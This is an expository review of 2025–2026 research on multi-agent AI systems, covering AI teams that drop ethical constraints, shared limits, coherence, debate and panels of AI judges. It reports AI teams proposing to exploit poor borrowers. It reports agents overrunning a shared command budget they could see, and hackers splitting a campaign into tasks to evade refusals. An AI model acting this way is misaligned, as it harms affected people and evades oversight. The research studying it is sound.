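*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks. Ten took place in a simulated consulting firm, where each client's request came with a profitable but unethical option modelled on a real case in which a US federal agency penalised a company. Agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web searcher exchanged emails, and one of them wrote the final proposal. The other two tasks were to write a program that recommends news articles and one that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. For these, a managing agent split the work among coding agents, which approved one another's contributions.

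The single agent received the same request. For the consulting tasks, the researchers also gave it a list of roles and told it to simulate a discussion among them before writing. Seven language models graded the proposals for business value and ethics on scales from 1 to 7. For the software tasks, the researchers could measure article views, misinformation, treatment costs and missed cases of sepsis directly, so they didn't need graders.

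With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics in both settings. One client was a bank that earned most from poorer borrowers who refinanced often or paid late fees. Shen and colleagues report that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on this task, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. In a published example, the single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed financial education instead. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and keeping them refinancing, and added a plan for defending this to regulators.

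Across the ten consulting tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics on the seven-point scale. They also refused more requests, and the graders gave refusals very high ethics scores. Among proposals that engaged with the request, the gap was still 2.27 points, so refusals explain only about a fifth of the overall gap.

The graders were AI models, so the researchers also had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing what had written them. The raters had to judge what each proposal would do if a company carried it out, and to give no credit for cautious wording. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings averaged 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for teams, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the AI graders. People also rated single agents higher, but by a smaller margin, so the AI graders may have exaggerated the gap. Only one person rated each proposal, so the researchers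 couldn't measure how much raters would agree with one another.

### What "aligned" means in this comparison

Here, "aligned" means aligned with the developer's published principles rather than with a fixed standard. Shen and colleagues count a team as misaligned to the extent that it behaves differently from the single agent, whether or not that agent met such a standard.

On the consulting tasks, the single agents probably came close to meeting one. A 5 on the ethics scale means that a proposal satisfies basic requirements with minor exceptions, and the single agents' proposals, excluding refusals, averaged 5.75. Subtracting the gap of 2.27 puts the teams at about 3.5, clearly below 5.

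The news task is much weaker evidence about aligned agents. The client wanted at least 5 million views from 50 recommended articles, with misinformation in fewer than 5 per cent of them, and the researchers designed the task so that no program could meet both requirements. In the published example, misinformation made up 88 per cent of the team's recommendations and 20 per cent of the single agent's, so the single agent also exceeded the client's limit.

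### Proposed causes and failed remedies

The transcripts suggest other causes besides narrow jobs, which led some agents to lose sight of the ethics of the whole plan. Agents who raised concerns often got no reply. When some refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them, so the agent who wrote the proposal heard mainly from those who had cooperated. Other agents added caveats to an unethical plan instead of rejecting it, which Shen and colleagues attribute to the agents' training to be helpful.

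In the news example, one agent wrote documentation that set a goal of minimising misinformation. Another wrote a ranking program that gave 70 per cent of its weight to an article's misinformation score and put the highest scores first. That program would have suited a list of suspicious articles for fact-checkers to review, so the agent that wrote it may have had a different, acceptable product in mind. If so, the agents combined parts of two good plans into a bad one, as in the database example.

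Peer approval didn't reliably catch such conflicts. In another run, an agent approved a colleague's script that maximised misinformation, although its own ranking method was more balanced. Team structure had little effect on ethics compared with the share of agents whose prompts told them to ignore it. Shen and colleagues found this across 90 consulting teams of 3 to 16 agents, including hierarchies, flat groups and groups that communicated through a central agent.

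Changing the model made a much bigger difference. This table shows how far teams fell below single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten consulting tasks | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendation | 0.14 | no significant change |

Even with Opus 4.5, a few teams scored very low on two consulting tasks, one about a car factory and the other about an election. The researchers suspect Opus 4.5's developer gave it extra training for work as an agent, but could not confirm this. They also tested three other models on the consulting tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap like that of Opus 4.1, most clearly when the prompts told agents to ignore ethics. GPT-4.1 had no gap because its single agents also scored low on ethics. GPT-5 mini's teams often failed to format their emails correctly, and its single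 agents did better on business. All five models date from 2025, so the size of the gap for current models is unknown.

### Information that never reaches the decision

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) describes two ways agents can fail together even though each acts sensibly on what it sees. They may all lack a fact that determines the right action, or every pair of their results may agree but the results can't all fit into one whole.

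Heng's first theorem gives the exact condition for the missing-fact case. Let C(x) be the set of acceptable actions when the true situation is x. An agent sees only an observation y, which several situations might produce. A rule that always picks an acceptable action exists if and only if, for every observation y,

the sets C(x), for all situations x that produce y, have at least one action in common.

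The agent can't tell these situations apart, so it takes the same action in all of them, and that action has to be acceptable in every one. Conversely, if the situations share an acceptable action, the rule can choose it.

In the database example, suppose Agent A can't see whether Agent B has copied the records. If A is allowed to wait, it can do so safely in either case. But suppose the server's lease ends tonight. A must erase the server if the records are safe, because the company won't pay for another month, and must extend the lease if they aren't. No action is right in both cases, so no rule can guarantee success. Adding more agents or letting them discuss the problem doesn't help if none of them can see what B did. If k situations look alike and each needs a different action, even choosing at random can't guarantee more than a 1/k chance of success.

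Heng tested this with GPT-6 Sol on 40 tasks. In each, the model read a log in which three teams had changed a shared setting, then had to name the current version. When Heng hid the last entry, three answers were equally plausible. The model then got between 12 and 17 of the 40 right, about the same as guessing, whether it reasoned longer, worked with a second agent as verifier or took a majority vote over five answers. When Heng added one sentence naming the current version, it got all 40 right. The theorem makes the poor results almost inevitable, but the test rules out the possibility that the tasks were too hard for the model.

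Often at least one agent does have the missing fact, but the group never uses it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents that discussed two options and then voted. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. For most of the models tested, groups chose correctly in only 17 to 36 per cent of cases, worse than chance, while groups of Claude Mythos 5 did so about 85 per cent of the time. Heng's theorem doesn't explain these failures, because the agents had enough information between them.

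Information can also go out of date before an agent acts on it. In a simulation of customer service at a phone company, Heng changed a figure after the agent had read it. Even with ordinary policy checks in place, the agent acted on the old figure in all ten runs.

### Limits that belong to nobody

Agents whose plans each respect a limit can still exceed it together, as with the two restarts in the service upgrade. Heng tested a shared limit on a software task by giving a planner, an executor and a verifier a joint budget of 20 commands. All the agents used GPT-6 Sol, and Heng ran each arrangement five times.

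| Arrangement | Runs over budget |
|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 |
| Team that sees a live count | 4 of 5 |
| Program refuses any command after the 20th | 0 of 5 |
| Executor may use 14 commands and verifier 6 | 0 of 5 |

Ordinary teams used 57 to 72 commands. Displaying the count lowered the median from 70 to 29. When a program enforced the limit, every run stopped at exactly 20, and average task progress was about the same (0.874 out of 1, compared with 0.860 before). Five runs is a small sample, but a change from five violations to none is unlikely to be due to chance. In an earlier trial, a similar program made no difference because it counted something other than the commands.

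Heng concludes that a limit on several agents needs an owner who can refuse. The experiment supports this as practical advice, but the agents were also at fault in the four violations with the count displayed. Agents acting at the same moment might overshoot by a command or two, but a median of 29 is too high to explain that way. An agent that sees the team has used its 20 commands and then runs another is breaking the rule itself. Better agents could in principle have kept to the limit without an enforcer, at least when taking turns. Without the count, they couldn't have known the total unless they kept one another informed.

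### Parts that agree in pairs but fit no whole

Heng illustrates the other failure with three agents working on one steel beam. The design agent converts the beam's length from metres to millimetres, the fabrication agent converts millimetres to inches, and the cost agent converts inches back to metres. The fabrication agent divides by 25 instead of 25.4, so a 1-metre beam becomes 1,000 millimetres, then 40 inches, then 1.016 metres. Each conversion can be reversed without loss, so testing any one of them for reversibility would not reveal the error, but no single length fits all three records.

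A network of reversible conversions is consistent if and only if going around any loop returns every value unchanged. To test this, a program can carry one agent's value to all the others along links that form no loop, then check each remaining link. A connected network of n agents and e links needs e − n + 1 such checks, so the three beam agents need one.

Anyone who knows that an inch is 25.4 millimetres could have caught the error from a single link. Loops matter more when no such standard exists, as when agents decide whether categories in different databases mean the same thing. Heng cites a theorem from database research that pairwise agreement always ensures overall consistency if the overlaps between agents form a tree, such as a chain from planner to coder to tester. If the overlaps form a loop, pairwise agreement may not be enough. Suppose the agents' answers A, B and C must satisfy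 A = B, B = C and A ≠ C. Any two of these conditions can hold together, but not all three. The same is true of p, q and not-r in the reviewers' case.

Heng looked for real examples in *ontologies*, which are formal lists of the concepts in a field. Matching programs had linked equivalent concepts between pairs of seven ontologies about organising conferences. In 23 of 45 sets of links from 2018 to 2024, a chain of links joined two different concepts from the same ontology, which could not have been found by checking any single pair of ontologies. In one common case from 2025, a chain joined "author" to "author of paper". Some of these chains may contain no error. In the 2025 data, 42 per cent of the links on these chains were missing from a list compiled by experts, compared with 27 per cent of other links, but the list is incomplete.

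Heng then gave GPT-6 Sol 40 tasks in which the candidate links contained a conflict of this kind. When one agent saw all the candidates, it left no conflicts. When separate agents each handled one pair of ontologies, the merged result contained a hidden conflict in 9 of the 40 tasks. A check of the whole network caught all nine, but a pairwise check caught none. To fix them, every agent on a faulty chain deleted its own link. The group lost 47 links to resolve nine conflicts, and its accuracy fell slightly, from 0.796 to 0.774 on a scale from 0 to 1.

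This is good evidence that dividing a task can itself cause contradictions, since the model and the candidates were the same in both arrangements. We can infer little about ordinary work from the rate of 9 in 40, because Heng chose tasks that already contained a conflict.

Some contradictions are easy to notice but still waste work. When Anthropic had up to 80 agents build a computer game together, teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents gave up on them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by rarely editing one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its changes.

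### How far these are failures of aggregation

Agents that divide a task usually don't judge one another's parts, so the voting theorems, which assume that every agent judges every question, don't strictly apply. They do apply if the agents would have had views on the whole task. Assigning each question to one agent satisfies independence and unanimity, so when the questions are richly connected, it can guarantee coherence only if the same agent answers all of them. Assigning linked forecasts to different models fails to guarantee coherence for a similar reason.

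A useful test is whether each agent would have produced an acceptable whole alone. The ontology case passes this test well, because one agent with the full view left no conflicts. The case of the ordinary teams that overspent may also pass, because a single agent stayed within the budget in all five runs, although Heng offers this only as a reference point, not as a controlled comparison.

The groups that chose the wrong property or job candidate don't pass the test. They lost information, and no member could have been expected to choose correctly from its own facts, but the groups' wrong choices didn't contradict anything.

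Most of the consulting results involve dropped constraints instead. The single agent produced an acceptable proposal, but the team's proposal wasn't a mixture of several acceptable ones. Some team members never considered the ethical requirement, and those who did lost influence over the result. A plan to exploit poor borrowers can also be internally consistent. It is incoherent only in that it violates a requirement on the whole plan, so checking that its parts agree would not expose the problem.

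### Whether alignment composes

A property *composes* if a group has it whenever every member does. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that safety doesn't always compose, because two agents that can't reach a forbidden goal separately may reach it together. For example, one agent might be able to read customer records but not contact anyone outside the company, while another can send emails but not read the records. Together they can leak the data. The proof needs only three capabilities, one of which requires the other two at once. This kind of failure can't happen if each capability depends on just one other.

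In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) reach the same conclusion about combining agents that are provably safe alone. They also prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a single agent with access to a computer will run a dangerous program, so certifying each agent is a problem even before the agents are combined.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson uses real cases to argue that agents that are safe individually are often unsafe together. In one case, hackers split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents. They did this to get around the agents' refusals, so the case doesn't show how often dividing a task in good faith goes wrong.

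"Alignment does not compose" is correct if it means that aligned agents don't guarantee an aligned group, and one counterexample is enough to show this. But some requirements do compose. If no agent ever sends customer records outside the company, the group doesn't either, because every action of the group is some agent's action. Similarly, if each agent stays within its own quota, the group stays within the sum of the quotas. A requirement composes when the whole is certain to meet it as long as every part meets its own requirements. This can fail when the requirement concerns a total, a combination of individually harmless actions, or parts that have to match.

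A developer could respond by aligning the whole team as a unit. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* objects that this only moves the problem, since the team will interact with people, institutions and other teams. That is true of society at large, but it is a weak objection to testing a team against a definite limit such as 20 commands. The same paper more helpfully argues that harmful results alone don't prove misalignment, and that the target should be fixed beforehand. For a divided task, a developer would write down the requirements on the whole before assigning the parts, then test the finished result against them. The small gaps for Opus 4.5 suggest that a well-trained model can sometimes keep to its standards in a team, but its persistent gap on the news task is a good reason not to assume it will.

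## Whether debate before voting removes the contradiction

The voting theorems take the members' judgments as fixed. If the three reviewers discuss the software change before they vote, some of them may change their answers, and the new majorities may be coherent. The majorities will be coherent even if the reviewers still disagree, as long as they differ along a single dimension, such as strictness.

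### Lining up the reviewers

List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, calls this condition *unidimensional alignment*, a term unrelated to AI alignment. The members can be lined up in a single order so that, on every question, those who say yes are on one side and those who say no are on the other. Majority voting therefore gives an odd-numbered group the middle member's full set of judgments. An even-numbered group accepts whatever both middle members accept and leaves open only the questions on which the vote is tied. List also proves that, when members' judgments meet this condition, majority voting is the only rule that treats members equally, applies the same test to every proposition, and gives consistent results that leave only ties open.

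The original reviewers can't form such a line, because each of them is alone on one question and would have to stand at an end. Now suppose that Reviewer 2 convinces Reviewer 3 that the change is irreversible:

| | Authorised (p)? | Reversible (q)? | Deploy (r)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Reviewer 2 | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer 3 | no | **no** | no |
| Majority | yes | no | no |

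The reviewers can now be arranged in the order 1, 2, 3. The majority verdicts match those of Reviewer 2, in the middle, and satisfy the policy. The reviewers disagree as much as before, since every question still splits them two to one and no two hold the same judgment set.

The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. If the change is in fact authorised and reversible, Reviewer 3 has given up a correct answer. The majorities were wrong only about r before, and now they are wrong about q too.

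Unidimensional alignment is sufficient for a group to be coherent, but not necessary. If two reviewers who answer no to everything joined the original three, the majority would reject all three propositions, which is coherent, even though the five still couldn't line up.

### Evidence from deliberative polls

Discussion might produce this kind of order by helping people agree on what their disagreement is about. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of choosing an energy source. People may come to see the issue as a trade-off between cost and the environment, and learn that coal is cheap but dirty, natural gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind power is the cleanest and most expensive. Someone who cares most about the environment will then rank wind first, gas second and coal third, and someone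 who cares most about cost will rank them in the opposite order.

These rankings are *single-peaked*, meaning the options can be put in an order where each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. If everyone's rankings are single-peaked on the same order, majority preferences can't form a cycle.

List and Luskin's team tested the idea with data from nine deliberative polls. In these polls, organisers interview a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together for a weekend of small-group discussions and sessions with experts. They then ask the participants the same questions again. The participants ranked three to five options on each of 13 issues, such as how Texas should meet its demand for electricity and whether Australia should become a republic.

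For each issue, the researchers found the order of options that made the largest share of rankings single-peaked. On average, that share rose by 10 percentage points after the weekend. It rose by 14 points on the seven issues that had received little public attention and by 12 points on three that had received somewhat more. It hardly changed on the three most familiar issues, where it was already about 75 per cent.

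Learning seems to have contributed more than agreement to the rise in single-peaked rankings. Among the half of participants who knew most about an issue after the weekend, the share with such rankings rose by 15 points, compared with 5 points among the rest. Growing agreement was not the cause, since an index of agreement on the best option fell slightly on average and rose on only four of the 13 issues.

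The polls are good evidence that disagreement can become more orderly without shrinking, though reading the briefing materials may have contributed as much as talking did. They are only indirect evidence about the reviewers' problem, because participants ranked options rather than judging linked propositions. Even after deliberation, more than a third of the rankings on the seven least familiar issues didn't fit the best available order.

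### Language models that become unanimous

Debate among language models can remove almost all disagreement. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) asked seven models from different providers, including Claude Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Kimi-K2.6, to judge whether each of 600 solutions to programming problems was correct. The models first judged alone. Then, in each of three debate rounds, they saw the other six models' verdicts and up to 400 characters of each one's reasoning. Shu determined which solutions were correct by running them on a full set of tests.

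On the 291 solutions that Shu could follow through every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5 to 95.2 per cent in the first round and reached 99.3 per cent by the third. The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8 to 92.4 per cent. Before the debate, the majority was wrong about 24 solutions, and at least one model dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, it was wrong about 22, and no model dissented on any of them. If a company sent only split verdicts to a human engineer, the engineer would have seen two thirds of the errors before the debate and none afterwards.

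Shu also repeated the first debate round with less information, to see what caused the agreement. This table covers the 280 solutions with usable verdicts in every version:

| What the models saw before judging again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| (First judgment, made alone) | 43% |
| Only a request to take a second look | 84% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78% |
| The other models' real verdicts, without reasons | 90% |
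| The real verdicts with reasons | 94% |

Most of the agreement would have formed without debate, and the reasons added only 4 percentage points. But the models also responded to one another's verdicts. When the verdicts were random, 89.5 per cent of the changes were towards the verdict most of the invented peers gave. In the real debate, 96.3 per cent of the changes were towards the majority verdict, but this is weaker evidence of conformity. The majority was usually right, so a model correcting its own mistake would also have moved towards it.

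The 291 solutions were easier than average because Shu had to drop a solution whenever any model gave no readable verdict, and this happened mostly on contested solutions. Leaving out the model that caused most of these failures gave nearly the same result.

Each of Shu's models answered only one question per solution, so their verdicts couldn't contradict one another as the reviewers' do. When questions are linked, conformity might not produce coherence. Suppose each of the original reviewers sees the other two's answers, adopts any answer they share, and otherwise keeps its own. Reviewer 1 switches to no on r, Reviewer 2 to yes on q, and Reviewer 3 to yes on p. All three now answer yes on p, yes on q and no on r, which violates the policy. A reviewer that checked its answers against the policy would have to refuse the switch or change a second answer too.

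The view that prevails can also depend on which models take part. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, had pairs of models decide who was to blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 0.6 per cent of its debates with Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Gemini changed its own in 41 per cent. When models spoke in turn instead of simultaneously, the order of speaking strongly affected GPT's and Gemini's verdicts, so debate can bring back the order-dependence that affects binding votes. Agreement was also less complete than in Shu's experiment, with between 9 and 17 per cent of the disputes unresolved after four rounds, perhaps because they had no clear right answer and the instructions warned against changing a verdict just to reach consensus.

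### Facts that disappear during discussion

A group can become coherent because its members stop mentioning the reasons they disagreed. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the background to 710 ethical disputes and 1,044 news issues into short factual statements and used GPT-5 to mark those that could affect a judgment. They gave each agent some of the facts and a starting yes-or-no position, then checked which facts still appeared in the agents' answers after each of three rounds.

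Before the discussion, the agents' answers together contained nearly all the critical facts. By the third round, between 22 and 72 per cent of those facts had disappeared from every agent's answer, depending on the model, the type of issue and who could see whose answers. GPT-4.1 lost the most, and Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 lost less. On news issues, GPT-4.1 agents lost 68 per cent of the critical facts in a full discussion but 19 per cent when they answered three times without seeing one another's answers, so interaction caused most of the loss.

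Some of this may be harmless. Agents that summarise a discussion have to leave things out, and a fact missing from the last answers may still have influenced them. To test whether judgments suffered, Wan and colleagues took clear-cut disputes that a single model had judged correctly with all the facts. The groups got 19 per cent of them wrong. This figure probably overstates the harm, because the test included only disputes the single model had judged correctly, and it might have got some of them wrong on a second attempt.

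Agents told to be stubborn continued to disagree more, but their answers lost about as many facts as those of agents without that instruction. Mixing model families helped somewhat. After three rounds on news issues, groups of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 retained 60 per cent of the critical facts, compared with 36 per cent for groups of different GPT versions.

In the reviewers' debate, the lost fact might be the missing signature that made Reviewer 3 doubt the authorisation. If nobody mentions in the last round that the signature is missing, all three may approve the change, and the group's judgments will be coherent because the evidence against deployment was lost.

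### Comparing models with citizen assemblies

Counting unanimous verdicts can't show whether a group has put its disagreements in order. The Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizen assemblies, comes closer. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank some policies. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate how similar their ratings are and how similar their rankings are, both as correlations, and then combine the results for the whole group:

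index = 1 − 2 × the average over all pairs of |similarity of ratings − similarity of rankings|

Two people who disagree about everything can still score well on the index if their policy preferences differ about as much as their reasons do. The index can distinguish this kind of disagreement from agreement on a conclusion alone, but it doesn't show whether majorities contradict each other or whether people's views can be ordered along a single line.

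*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports 1,980 runs with groups of five agents on 12 topics that human assemblies had discussed. The 11 set-ups used models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In a third of the runs, the agents answered the survey twice without discussion, and in the rest they held two rounds of discussion in between. When the agents had detailed instructions on how to deliberate, discussion raised the index by about 0.029 compared with the runs without it, while the human assemblies' scores rose by about 0.099. The models' gain varied by topic, from about 0.24 for a local question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, to below zero for Swiss healthcare reform and for begging in Uppsala, Sweden.

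Before the discussion, the agents' answers were on average only a third as far apart as those of the human participants, so there was much less disagreement to structure. The humans moved closer together as they deliberated, while the agents moved slightly further apart. This differs from the near-unanimity in Shu's experiment, but Flechtner's agents started close together and answered dozens of graded questions instead of giving one verdict.

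In a pilot with 60 discussions, Flechtner gave agents personas based on real participants' answers. This made their starting views more varied than the humans', but the index did not improve. The agents came to agree more about the considerations without agreeing more about the policies. The pilot covered only three topics and two models, so it is weak evidence against personas in general.

### Debates that split an argument into parts

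In some debates, the judge examines only one small part of an argument. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this kind of debate in 2018 for questions whose answers are too hard for people to check. One AI defends a claim by splitting it into subclaims, and a second AI picks one to dispute. They repeat this until a person can judge the remaining subclaim directly.

The scheme fails if a false argument has a flaw that nobody can locate. Suppose a debater says that a very large number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. The opponent then knows that at least one subclaim is false but has to guess which. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

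If exactly one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, each has a 90 per cent chance of being true. A judge who accepts whatever is probably true would then accept all ten despite knowing that one is false, which is an instance of the lottery paradox.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, therefore replace the opponent with an *estimator*, which gives probabilities and doesn't have to find the flaw. The debate works as follows:

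1. The other debater, called the *prover*, says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every possible combination of true and false subclaims. The program draws one combination at random and works out whether the claim would then be true.
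4. If the prover named a direction, it gains or loses in proportion to the difference between that result and the earlier probability, depending on whether the direction was right. The estimator's payoff is the reverse.
5. The prover picks a subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round. In the last round, human judgment takes the place of the random draw.

Suppose the estimator gives r a probability of 0.8. The prover calls this too high and splits r into p and q. If the estimator then gives p and q a 0.5 probability of both being true, the prover gains 0.3 on average, multiplied by the weight of that round. The estimator's probabilities within a round are always coherent because they come from a single distribution. It loses by being incoherent between rounds, much as it would to a Dutch book, but only if the prover can predict which way its probabilities will move.

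### What the estimator has to achieve

The estimator's probabilities don't have to be accurate on every question. They have to be *indistinguishable* from the truth by any test the prover can carry out. If x is a question, h(x) the estimator's probabilities and f a test with a score between −1 and 1, then

|average of f(x, true answers, h(x)) − average of f(x, answers drawn from h(x), h(x))| < δ

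where δ is a small number and both averages cover the whole range of questions. With the ten subclaims, the estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. The prover can't find a subclaim whose probability is badly wrong, so it has almost nothing to gain.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results for a debate with d levels of splitting. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the claim changes with probability at most ρ × ε, so ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. The first result is that an honest prover who can answer every subclaim correctly and has a ρ-stable argument can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, except on a small share of questions.

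The second result doesn't need stability. For any prover, there is an estimator that holds its average payoff to at most

(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where the estimator can make η as small as it likes by doing more computation. With ρ = 2 and d = 3, an honest prover with stable arguments earns at least 0.0625 per debate, while one that answers 60 per cent of the questions correctly earns at most 0.0375 plus η. Training on these payoffs therefore rewards correct answers. An honest prover whose only arguments are unstable may lose, so the method can reject true claims. The original 2025 proof contained an error in how it defined stability, which a revised version corrected in July 2026.

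Stability is hard to satisfy for the kind of constraint that causes the reviewers' problem. If p and q are both true, and the estimator is wrong about each 10 per cent of the time but never about both at once, it will be wrong about r 20 per cent of the time, so ρ is 2. For a claim that requires 100 conditions to hold, ρ is 100. By contrast, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most of them do has a ρ of only 4, however many studies there are.

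The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows in proportion to ρ^d. When every subclaim in an argument is essential, this is about the number of basic steps in the argument, so debate saves little over checking every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to a computer proof checker and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

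Another obstacle is the amount of computation the estimator needs. The bound on it includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims per round, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. Its construction needs the true answers at every step, so developers would have to find a comparable estimator through training.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to do this with small models, starting with the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The models debated multiple-choice questions about long passages, and larger models judged the final subclaims. The prover and estimator settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a basic mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn from them. But the models may simply have been too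 weak, since the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability even before training. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator to match the larger models' verdicts instead of giving it the reverse of the prover's payoff, so the experiment didn't fully test the game in the theorem.

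## Panels of AI judges

Developers often use language models to judge other models' output because there is too much of it for people to read. To guard against a single judge's mistakes, they can have several judges vote on the same output. If an acceptable output has to meet two criteria, the panel can vote on each criterion (the premise-based procedure) or on the overall verdict (the conclusion-based procedure). The two procedures disagree exactly when the majorities on the criteria contradict the majority on the verdict.

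### Voting on criteria or on the verdict

Suppose three judges check an AI-written summary, which must be both complete and faithful to its source. Each judge is right about each criterion 70 per cent of the time, and all six judgments are independent.

A majority is right about a criterion if all three judges are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), for a total probability of 0.784. If the summary meets both criteria, a panel that votes on each criterion approves it when both majorities are right, with probability 0.784² = 0.615. A single judge approves the summary only if right about both criteria, with probability 0.7² = 0.49, so a majority of the three judges approves it with probability 0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51 = 0.485.

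If a criterion fails, each judge accepts it by mistake with probability 0.3, and a majority does so with probability 0.216. A panel that votes on criteria then approves a summary with one fault with probability 0.784 × 0.216, and one with two faults with probability 0.216². For a vote on the verdict, the chance that a single judge approves falls from 0.49 to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 with one fault and 0.3² = 0.09 with two. The table shows how often the panel approves:

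| | Both criteria hold | One fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on each criterion | 61.5% | 16.9% | 4.7% |
| Vote on the verdict | 48.5% | 11.4% | 2.3% |

Voting on the verdict is always the stricter procedure, because any majority that approves the summary also accepts both criteria. It therefore leads to fewer wrong approvals but more wrong rejections.

List builds on work by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who distinguished reaching the right verdict from reaching it for the right reasons. If the reasons matter, voting on each criterion is always at least as good as voting on the verdict. In this example, votes on the criteria give the right answer on both 61.5 per cent of the time, regardless of which criteria the summary meets, while most of the judges are individually right about both only 48.5 per cent of the time. If the summary has one fault, a vote on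 the verdict correctly rejects it 88.6 per cent of the time, but often without most of the judges having identified the fault. That matters if another model has to correct the summary, but not if the company discards it.

Adding judges helps voting on criteria much more than voting on the verdict. Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, calculate the results for 11 judges of the same accuracy. Voting on criteria approves 85 per cent of outputs that meet both criteria and 7 per cent of those with one fault. Voting on the verdict approves 47 per cent and 1.5 per cent respectively. Voting on the verdict approves slightly fewer good outputs with 11 judges than with three, because each judge has a less than even chance of accepting both criteria.

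### What a wrong approval costs

If the summary has no fault, the chance that the two procedures disagree is 6 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3², or 13.0 per cent, by the earlier formula for contradictory majorities. That pattern of votes requires four right judgments and two wrong ones. With one fault, the pattern requires three of each, so the chance is 6 × 0.7³ × 0.3³, or 5.6 per cent.

The ratio of these probabilities is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If faultless summaries and summaries with one fault are equally common, voting on criteria prevents about 2.3 wrong rejections for every wrong approval it adds. It is therefore better unless a wrong approval does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. Alabert and Farré prove this rule for three judges of any accuracy above one half. For judges who are right 90 per cent of the time, the limit is nine times as much harm.

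Alabert and Farré weigh error rates, so a company would also have to consider how common faults are. If nine summaries in ten are faultless and the rest have one fault, the limit rises from 2.3 to 21. If only one in ten is faultless, the limit falls to about 0.26, and voting on the verdict is cheaper unless a wrong rejection costs nearly four times as much as a wrong approval. A panel that checks mostly good work can therefore vote on criteria even when a wrong approval costs much more than a wrong rejection.

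For panels of seven or more, Alabert and Farré propose a rule between voting on criteria and voting on the verdict. The panel approves an output if the judges who accept both criteria outnumber those who reject the first and outnumber those who reject the second. With 11 judges who are right 75 per cent of the time, and equal numbers of faultless and single-fault outputs, voting on criteria is best if a wrong approval is up to about seven times as bad as a wrong rejection. The intermediate rule is best from there to about 55 times, and voting on the verdict is best beyond that. These figures assume that the judges make their mistakes independently.

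### Cycles in pairwise comparisons

Many AI judges compare two outputs at a time instead of checking each against criteria. Their preferences can then form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A panel can produce a cycle even if every judge ranks the outputs consistently:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | A | B | C |
| Judge 2 | B | C | A |
| Judge 3 | C | A | B |

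Judges 1 and 3 prefer A to B, Judges 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and Judges 2 and 3 prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the French mathematician who described it in the eighteenth century. If each judge picked one of the six possible rankings at random, the majority preferences would form a cycle 5.6 per cent of the time (12 of 216 combinations).

A single judge can also have cyclic preferences. Suppose the rows of the table are three criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and brevity, and the judge prefers whichever output does better on more of them. It will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A every time. If the judge instead follows one row picked at random each time it answers, it will prefer A to B two thirds of the time, and likewise B to C and C to A.

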